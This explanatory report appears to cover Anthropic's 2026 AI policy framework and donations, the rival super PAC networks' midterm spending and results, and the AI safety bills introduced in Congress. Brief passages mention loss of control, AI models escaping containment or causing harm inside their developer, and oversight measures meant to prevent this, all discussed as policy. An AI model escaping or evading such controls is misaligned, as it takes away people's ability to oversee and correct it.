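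The other was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The trained model gains much of the other's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers can distil their own models without harming anyone, but Anthropic accused Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and foreign data centres, and more money for enforcement. It asked Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, and wanted to make it easier for American companies to share information about them. It also supported the Trump administration's effort to sell American AI abroad.

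Opponents of export controls worry that shortages push China to build its own chip industry and to train models more efficiently. Anthropic replied that China had begun its large chip programmes years before the controls, and that finding better training methods also takes a lot of computing power. It also quoted Chinese executives who complained about the lack of chips. Their complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt, but weaker evidence that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of one or two years, which Anthropic said only "may be possible".

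Anthropic argued in the paper that in a close race with China, companies would hurry models to market without adequate precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. A larger lead would leave time for tests and outside reviews. But American developers also race each other, and a lead over China does not slow that race. Slowing it would still require domestic rules like those in Anthropic's framework.

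### What the two political networks wanted

Public First Action campaigned on a broader set of issues and in less detail. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that in February the group was asking candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general to fill in a questionnaire on transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblower protection, and the division of power between Washington and the states. Axios reported that when the group announced its $80 million in June, Stewart likewise spoke of protecting children and defending American workers.

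In its first Tennessee advertisement, Public First Action supported two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second would write into law the president's call for a national AI framework, made in his executive order against state AI laws. This complicates Public First Action's position, because it has fought attempts to override those laws. Carson, however, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach of its own. He and Anthropic therefore held much the same view, though Anthropic had specified how strong the federal law would have to be.

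Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Leading the Future mainly wanted to elect people who would support one federal policy instead of many state ones. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said a national framework should create jobs, beat China and protect "kids, users and communities". But he told CNBC that the network did not oppose state laws, and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act.

The table compares Anthropic's proposals with what the leaders of the two networks said and did. A dash means the leaders took no position in the statements described here.

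| | Anthropic | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Only by a federal law at least as strong as its framework, and only on the subjects that law covers | Only as part of a comprehensive federal approach | Wants one national framework, but accepts the RAISE Act |
| Testing | Compulsory for four catastrophic dangers, with outside review | Stewart wants tests before release | – |
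| Penalties | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue | Its network backed Alex Bores, who wanted larger fines than New York adopted | Accepts the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $3 million |
| Export controls | Tighter limits on chips, chipmaking machines and foreign data centres | Supports controls on AI chips | Opposes policies that help China, but its launch statement does not mention chips |
| Liability | No immunity for companies that follow the federal rules | – | – |
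| Child safety | Leaves states free to legislate | Advertised for the Kids Online Safety Act | Wants protection for children in a national framework |

The networks came closest to agreeing on child protection. The White House's legislative framework would also leave general state child protection laws in force, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

On preemption, Leading the Future called for a national framework, which could be either strict or very light. Its leaders suggested in April that they preferred a light one, when they described rapid development and light regulation as vital to competing with China, according to Axios.

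### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company shapes regulation to benefit itself. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

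Sacks's views also mattered to the midterm campaign. Two months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that Leading the Future would align with his position on regulation. After the second donation, James Andrew Lewis made a similar complaint in the New York Post, and Molly White's Citation Needed attributes the charge to unnamed "critics".

Other allies of the president attacked Anthropic for a different reason. On 27 August 2026 a federal court set aside the government's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected that Anthropic was an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This complaint is about how Anthropic treats a customer, not whether its proposed rules would hurt competitors. A company concerned only with profit would probably have avoided the dispute.

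Dario Amodei answered Sacks within days. He wrote that startups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic repeated that its policies would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

Public First Action had to respond to a related suspicion that it served its largest known donor. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also given money. Such gifts would show that support for the group extended beyond Anthropic, but most of the donations are secret, and an employee's gift is weak evidence of what the employer wants.

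### Who would bear the cost

The charge is weak when applied to small startups. Few could afford to train a model above the computing threshold, and any that did would still be exempt if they were below the financial threshold.

It is stronger for companies just above the line. Testing staff, security and outside reviews cost money whether a developer is large or medium-sized. If compliance cost $30 million a year, a company with $600 million in revenue would spend 5 per cent of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.06 per cent. A growing competitor could face that expense just as it began to challenge the leaders. The actual costs would depend on how the agency wrote the rules.

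Anthropic would probably have less to change than some of the other largest companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary safety rules, already provided for risk reports and external review in April, two months before the company proposed making both compulsory. Anthropic also said it gave its models to the American and British governments' AI testing bodies before release. A rival without these practices would have to develop them. Anthropic may have proposed the rules out of self-interest, or it may simply have proposed for everyone what it thought safe enough to adopt itself.

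The framework would also be harder on companies that publish their model weights for anyone to download. The agency could act if a model remained dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account", and users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. A developer also couldn't easily restrict a model that thousands of people had already copied. Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the weights private, so it could add filters or cut off users. The framework would therefore give Anthropic a commercial advantage, though the difference in risk is real.

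Anthropic would gain most directly from the measures against China. Chinese developers offer cheap alternatives to its products, and tighter chip controls would make it harder for them to keep up. A ban on distillation attacks would protect Anthropic's models. Depending on how Congress worded the ban, it might also discourage American startups from training on the outputs of larger models. Anthropic's complaint, however, concerned fraudulent accounts run from China.

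Other provisions would burden Anthropic considerably. The power to block releases would mainly affect the companies with the most capable models, and Mythos Preview put Anthropic among them. Evaluators could publicly contradict its safety claims. Fines tied to worldwide revenue would grow with its sales. By opposing a deal in which Congress would override state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones, Anthropic also accepted that it might have to follow many different state rules, which its competitors were spending heavily to avoid.

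Taken together, the domestic rules look like a poor way to protect Anthropic from startups and a somewhat better way to protect it from medium-sized and open-weight rivals. The case that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest is strongest on China policy, where its commercial aims and its stated security aims support the same policies. Its conduct there shows little about which matters more to it.

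### Objections that the rules are too weak

Some campaigners wanted governments to go much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Anthropic's framework would not meet that demand, because it restricts the release of dangerous models but doesn't limit the training of more powerful ones.

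A company could therefore build a model that nobody knew how to control, and the agency's main remedies would apply only once the company put it to use. This matters most for loss of control, because a model might cause harm inside the company that made it. The risk reports would cover especially dangerous internal models, but they would appear only every six months. Anthropic wrote that they might have to become more frequent if progress sped up.

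Someone who supports Anthropic's aims could still find the proposed enforcement too weak. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework called for mandatory independent testing and for authority to "block or delay deployments". But lawmakers could follow the framework's firm recommendations without giving the government that authority, or they could let the government use it only after the developer or its evaluator had admitted the danger.

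Anthropic defended the proposals as "necessary first steps" and warned that waiting for perfect policy would mean having none as the worst risks approached. This is a reasonable argument for passing the framework rather than doing nothing, but a less persuasive one for making the blocking power optional. By Anthropic's own account, AI was moving faster than legislators, so they might not take a second step in time.

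## August to November 2026: the candidates backed and how they fared

In July Carson expected the Public First network to go from 11 races to between 50 and 60 by November. The network entered far fewer races for Congress. Citation Needed had found spending on 14 congressional races by late October, and on 7 November Bloomberg reported that 10 of the network's 17 congressional candidates had won. Carson may also have been counting state contests and advertisements about officeholders, which those figures leave out.

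### How the network chose whom to support

Public First Action had begun in February by asking candidates for federal and state office to fill in a questionnaire on AI. According to Axios, the group wanted to find allies and make AI policy a standard campaign topic. It did not require candidates to agree with it on everything. It backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska mainly for opposing the sale of AI chips to foreign adversaries, and Alex Mealer of Texas despite Mealer's praise for Trump's plan to override state AI laws.

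In the summer the group turned to Republicans, with the $15 million project it had announced four days before Anthropic's second gift. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that more than $7 million would go on a first round of ads. These ads supported Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida. The group planned to run ads over the following month for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology. It also wanted to reward members who had kept preemption out of the annual defence bill. Some of the money would pay for polls of conservatives.

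Axios called the campaign a project to support Republican candidates in the midterms. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* described it as support for lawmakers who had backed guardrails. The Examiner's description is more accurate for at least one of them, Hawley, who was not up for election in 2026. An ad thanking him could still encourage him to keep pushing for AI rules.

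Donalds was running for governor of Florida, and Leading the Future had put $5 million behind his campaign in February, so two networks founded to oppose each other were both promoting him. Either they interpreted his views on AI differently, or both wanted the goodwill of someone who might soon govern a large state.

Almost half of the budget went to ads praising named politicians. Several of them were running for office, which would have made it harder to justify spending Anthropic's restricted money on those ads.

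### Ricketts, Poindexter and Hern

When Anthropic made its second gift, Reuters named three candidates the network's committees had supported. Ricketts, the best known, had campaigned for chip controls and voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. In February, Defending Our Values PAC began running ads for him that praised his position on chips.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the PAC's spending on Ricketts at $274,485, based on FEC filings. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, puts it at $262,625. Ricketts beat the independent Dan Osborn by 50.3 per cent to 43.7 per cent.

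Public First's network deserves very little credit for Ricketts's result against Osborn. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, it spent the money in Ricketts's primary, months before he faced Osborn. In the general election, the cryptocurrency network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 49 times what Public First's committee had spent on Ricketts in total. White thought Fairshake mainly wanted to protect an ally on the Senate Banking Committee.

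Brian Poindexter, a Democrat, was challenging Representative Max Miller in Ohio's 7th district. He had no voting record in Congress, so the network had to judge him by what he said he would do. Citation Needed's tally up to late October does not include him among the network's eight largest sums, the smallest of which was $740,300, so the network had spent less than that on him. By then it had spent only about $800,000 supporting all Democrats other than Alex Bores and Valerie Foushee.

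Poindexter defeated Rep. Max Miller, an Ohio Republican. Miller had faced pressure to resign and domestic abuse allegations centred on his ex-wife and young daughter, according to CBS News' *Embattled GOP Rep. Max Miller loses reelection in Ohio* (2026). These troubles were unconnected with AI and are enough to explain his loss in a year when Democrats took more than two dozen House districts from Republicans.

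The largest of the three sums, $808,300, went to Kevin Hern, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Oklahoma. His record matches the network's aims less closely than Ricketts's does. In May 2025 Hern voted for the House budget bill that contained the moratorium. That vote is weak evidence that he favored the moratorium, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending and almost every House Republican supported it.

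Oklahoma's seat was so safe that White left it out of a list of contested races, and Hern presumably kept it Republican. Help could have made a difference in the primary but not in the general election.

The pro-Ricketts ads about chips were unusual. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks had put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races by election day, but that their television and digital ads largely avoided AI. Public First Action had wanted to make AI a normal subject of campaigns, but its own super PACs mostly campaigned on other issues.

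### Florida, Alabama and Colorado

The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Public First's Republican committee spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, according to Sataua, while Leading the Future's Democratic committee, Think Big, spent about $260,000 on the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by 51.5 per cent to 46.4.

Public First's network spent about $1.6 million on the district's Republican primary, nearly twice what it spent supporting Singer and six times as much as Think Big spent. The total includes $740,300 that Citation Needed lists as spent against Daniel Franzese, another Republican. That money must have been meant to help Singer win the nomination. Singer became the nominee but lost the general election.

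Much the same thing happened in Alabama's 2nd district, where the network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary. The state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans, but the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, still beat him. The network won ten of its first eleven contests but finished with only ten winners out of seventeen, because many of its early victories were nominations and some of the nominees, including these two, lost in November.

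The network did much better in Colorado's 8th district, where Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had sponsored what Curi called the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. Public First Action had helped pay for $2 million of advertising in the Democratic primary through Latino Victory Fund. By White's count, the network spent another $600,000 against Evans in the general election.

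Most of that $600,000 appears to have come very late. By late October, Citation Needed had recorded $838,300 of network spending against Republicans, all but about $98,000 of it against Franzese, so at least $500,000 of the spending against Evans must have entered the records in the last two weeks. Rutinel is the network's strongest example of a candidate with a real record on AI who won a contested seat with its help. He also had $977,000 of primary support from You Can Push Back, the super PAC that the Anthropic investor Chris Larsen funds.

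### Why the network's total is so much larger than the trackers'

Bloomberg reported that the network claimed to have spent more than $63 million. Citation Needed's tally in late October was $23.3 million. The different dates explain some of the gap, but Transformer's count of 1 December still showed only $26.4 million in independent expenditures by the network's super PACs. About $37 million of the claimed spending does not appear in the federal tallies.

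The trackers count only independent expenditures, so they exclude an ad that thanks a senator for supporting chip controls. The ads planned for mid-July to mid-August would also have run before the reporting window opened on 4 September, though some may have fallen within the shorter window before a primary.

If Public First Action carried out the whole Republican project, that accounts for $15 million. The federal tallies would also leave out polling, lobbying, salaries and advertising in state races, such as Marsha Blackburn's in Tennessee. They credit the $2 million of advertising in Colorado's primary to Latino Victory Fund, although Public First Action was behind it.

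The network may also have counted some dollars twice. Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its super PACs by the end of September. If the $63 million is the total that all four organisations paid out, including payments to one another, closer to $39 million left the network. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

The missing $37 million is close to the $40 million that Anthropic gave, which the network could lawfully spend on issue advertising, polling and lobbying. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the network could have spent almost all of Anthropic's money by November without it appearing in a tally of election spending.

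### Leading the Future's quiet autumn

Axios had reported in July that pro-AI money was ready for the midterms, but most of it went unspent. Sataua quotes figures from The Intercept showing that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million across its network. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that the network spent about $10 million on those races in the end, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million.

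Public First was not much more willing than the other network to spend on close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was, and found that AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

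OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also withdrawn his offer of a second $25 million to the Leading the Future network, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The lost donation cannot explain why the network spent so little, since it ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". By that account, the network held back because open support from the AI industry had become a liability for candidates.

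Its largest contest in the general election supports Claypool's view. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican committee, and a super PAC called Building the Future together spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. White puts AI money in the race at nearly $4.1 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

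The nickname may have hurt Graham, but Democrats did not need it to win in places where they usually lose. They also took Senate seats in Kansas, where White found only $81,000 of AI spending, and in Texas, where the industry money on White's list came from cryptocurrency groups.

Leading the Future had close races outside South Carolina, although *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) described that race as its only close one. American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district, and Flint conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag. In North Carolina's 1st district, the network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win her Republican primary, but she lost the general election to the incumbent, Don Davis. Moskowitz, whom the network also backed, won in Florida.

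Spending in safe seats can still be worthwhile for an industry. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyal politicians and improves a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Public First's $808,300 for Hern and much of Leading the Future's autumn spending look like the same kind of investment.

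### Groups that did campaign on AI

While the two large networks avoided the subject, newer organisations tried to win votes with it. The most prominent was Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with money from technology workers. Its super PAC had less than $400,000 on 30 June. By mid-October, the super PAC and its affiliated nonprofit had raised $11.7 million, according to Curi.

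Guardrails ran ads in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California about candidates' positions on AI, and attacked members of both parties. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout, more than Leading the Future had spent on her in the primary. Some Democrats complained that opposing members of their party might help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, who called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living. El-Sayed wanted a new cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, which went well beyond anything Anthropic had proposed. He beat the Republican Mike Rogers, who had more than $1 million in support from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. That group also backed Republican Senate candidates in Iowa, Maine and Kansas,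 all of whom lost.

Another Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans' record on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Groups in favour of AI safety, together with individual donors, had spent $48 million on federal races by mid-October, according to an analysis given to Curi.

Some of this money, like much of the earlier spending for Bores, was a direct response to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing the network's early fundraising because he did not want a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to frighten politicians into silence.

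Shaunna Thomas, the executive director of Guardrails, proposed a demanding test for the election. Candidates who took the AI industry's money and opposed real regulation would have to lose, and people would have to see the money and the opposition as a central reason. Buckhout and Graham were two such candidates, and both lost. Whether people saw this as a central reason for their losses depends on how much else was going on in November.

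### What the results can prove

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Republican seats in the Senate, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, which by some measures would be their best result since Watergate.

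The table lists candidates in contested general elections whom one of the two networks supported during the year. The sums come from Sataua, White and Citation Needed, and include some spending on primary campaigns.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
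| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | Public First | Less than $740,000 by late October | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million, with an allied super PAC | Lost |
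| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |

Of the nine candidates, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Ricketts, whose opponent was not a Democrat. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI network had helped them. Public First's side won three of these contests and lost two, but two of its winners were Democrats and both of its losers were Republicans.

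The money may still have had an effect. Singer lost by five points and might have lost by eight without it. But the sums were small compared with everything else that influenced voters in November, and with so few races, nobody can separate an effect of a point or two from the national swing.

White's broader figures are also inconclusive. In the first twelve competitive races called, crypto and AI super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But about $64 million of the losing-side total was crypto spending on the Ohio Senate race, so the totals reflect Fairshake's record much more than that of AI money.

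### How much voters cared about AI

Very few people voted mainly because of AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, less than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, compared with 22 per cent for the economy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3 per cent called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI was "literally the bottom option", with 1 per cent saying it had driven their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

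Brad Carson argued that a small group can decide a close race. Politics, he wrote, is about "stitching together intense voters", even if they are a small part of the electorate. If 1 per cent of voters chose a candidate because of AI, and four fifths of them favoured the one who wanted stricter rules, that candidate's lead would grow by 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6 of a percentage point. In the races above in Nebraska, South Carolina, Florida, Montana and North Carolina, the winners led by between 3.3 and 6.6 points, so on those assumptions voters with AI as their main concern could not have decided any of them.

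AI may have mattered more as part of other complaints. Hashim and colleagues argued that it fed into worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. They cited campaign messaging as evidence. In almost half of the key House battlegrounds, the Democrats' "red box" mentioned AI or data centres. Party committees post these suggested messages on public web pages so that friendly super PACs can use them without breaking the coordination rules. According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centres.

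Campaigns pay for polling and have good reason to use messages that work, so this evidence deserves some weight. Chow (2026) went further in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluding that anger over data centres contributed to the Democratic victories. But campaigns can misjudge an issue or copy one another, and an ad that mentions electricity costs may work because voters are worried about those costs rather than angry about data centres.

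The clearest votes on an AI-related issue were on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and opponents of data centres won 40 of them. Mills reported that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review such projects. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

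These results are strong evidence that people do not want a data centre nearby, but weak evidence that they support what Public First Action wanted. A resident may oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity prices without having a view on whether Anthropic should test its models for biological risks. The network's Republican committee was neutral on data centres in June. Still, respondents to Buchanan's poll put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on. Voters seem to have wanted tougher treatment of AI companies but not to have chosen candidates for that reason.

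The polls show that AI was a minor issue, but they don't show whether the networks' money moved votes, because most of the networks' ads were about other subjects.

### How each side explained the outcome

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Leading the Future did lose its biggest contest of the autumn. But most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, and Public First had spent the summer promoting Republicans. Hashim's judgement that the safety groups "won big" is also generous, since ten of Public First's seventeen candidates won.

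Industry-backed groups had a different explanation ready before the election. According to Hashim and colleagues, these groups argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups would take credit for victories they had not caused. The polls support the first claim, and the Democratic sweep makes the second hard to refute. But the argument is awkward for Leading the Future, because if AI does not change votes, voters will not punish politicians for supporting AI rules any more than for opposing them.

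Leading the Future preferred to emphasize that it backed candidates in both parties. By October it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. It told Curi that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and that people serious about safety should be "building a broad coalition". A grateful incumbent in a safe seat is as useful to such a coalition as the winner of a close race.

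The election may have changed politicians' fears more than voters' opinions. Fairshake's reputation rested largely on Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he won. Because he won in a Democratic landslide, his victory is no better evidence of what the money could do than his defeat was. But legislators who took that defeat as a warning against opposing a rich industry can now weigh his victory against it.

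## November and December 2026: what became of the policy aims

Anthropic gave its $40 million to change policy, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the safety rules the company wanted. Members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for regulating frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called two of them the strongest and most comprehensive AI legislation to date.

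### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

The Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The outgoing Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation in time. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

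From January, Democrats will control the committees and the timetable, but they cannot pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. If Democrats hold 56 seats, as Transformer thought possible the morning after the election, they will need four Republicans. Budget bills need only a simple majority, and in 2025 Republicans tried to use one to pass their moratorium on state AI laws. But senators can strike provisions that have little to do with money, which would probably rule out most safety rules.

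President Trump could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and, even if they reached 261 seats in the House, 29 Republican representatives.

Trump has so far preferred agreements with companies. Technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated some of the language used in it. Franzen reported that the accord relied on company-run safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards, and did not create a statutory regulator. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Independent evaluation, one of Anthropic's main requests, may therefore begin under a voluntary agreement. The accord left open the possibility of later legislation,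 so a veto is not certain.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the first version of this bill. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, two days after Anthropic announced its second gift. It replaced a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that had drawn heavy criticism for overriding state laws, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

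The July bill would have required risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents describing a model and its tests). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these duties depended on the developer's size. The bill would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That computing threshold is ten times the one Anthropic had proposed, so the bill would have missed some models Anthropic wanted to cover.

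The FRONTIER Act's sponsors include three Republicans and two Democrats, according to LegiScan. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, which later spent money on Senate races, called the bill "a serious step forward" in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in force. The July version would have overridden state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. The new version still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking, and no other Republican backs it. Dropping preemption made the bill more acceptable to supporters of state regulation, but it may have lost Trahan the Republican votes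 that any AI law will need.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced a bill on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under its licensing system, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. No Republican has signed on to the bill.

In September, Senator Schiff had already written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had failed to regulate social media and could not repeat the mistake with AI. He thought one of the most promising ideas was to put truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

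Licensing would be less of a break with current practice than it sounds. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the Trump administration had in effect already built a licensing system after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Yet Trump's 2 June executive order said that the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing. A law could give developers published criteria and a way to appeal, which they may lack when officials decide informally.

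### The SAFE AI Act

The third proposal comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to a second release carried by Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. They were still asking for comments and had not formally introduced a bill.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, used it. Anthropic's framework relied mainly on reports every six months to reveal dangerous internal models. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

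The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI improves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could cap the growth of a company's model capabilities or the resources used to develop them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

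Most of these measures, including the standards and routine testing, would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, they would take effect around the end of 2028. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

Jacobs said the bill would be "a floor – not a ceiling", leaving states free to go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy stressed that Utah could set its own safeguards.

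### The bills beside Anthropic's requests

The first four rows of the table list what Anthropic asked for when it announced its second donation. The fifth gives its position on state laws from the framework it published in June. A dash means Hashim and colleagues do not describe the bill's penalties.

| Anthropic's request | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
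| Governments can verify safety claims | Yes, but no binding safety standards | Yes, before approving a release | Yes, against government standards |
| Independent evaluation | By independent organisations | By independent organisations | By government evaluators inside companies |
| Civil penalties | – | – | Yes |
| Power to slow or block deployment | Yes | Yes, no release without approval | Yes, with emergency orders and limits on the growth of capabilities |
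| Preemption only by an equally strong federal law | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

All three would give Anthropic most of what it requested, and the SAFE AI Act would go considerably further. In July Anthropic described its own framework as the strongest proposal "from any frontier lab or policymaker to date", but by December it no longer was.

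### Anthropic's own draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill, and Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October. The bill is the best guide to what the company would accept from Congress. It included the requested power to block models, but that power would be hard to use. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

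The Commerce Department would have to prove this in a federal court. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

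Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In its framework, Anthropic had suggested licences and ratings to prevent this.

The draft would also have overridden frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim therefore thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law, but found it better than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

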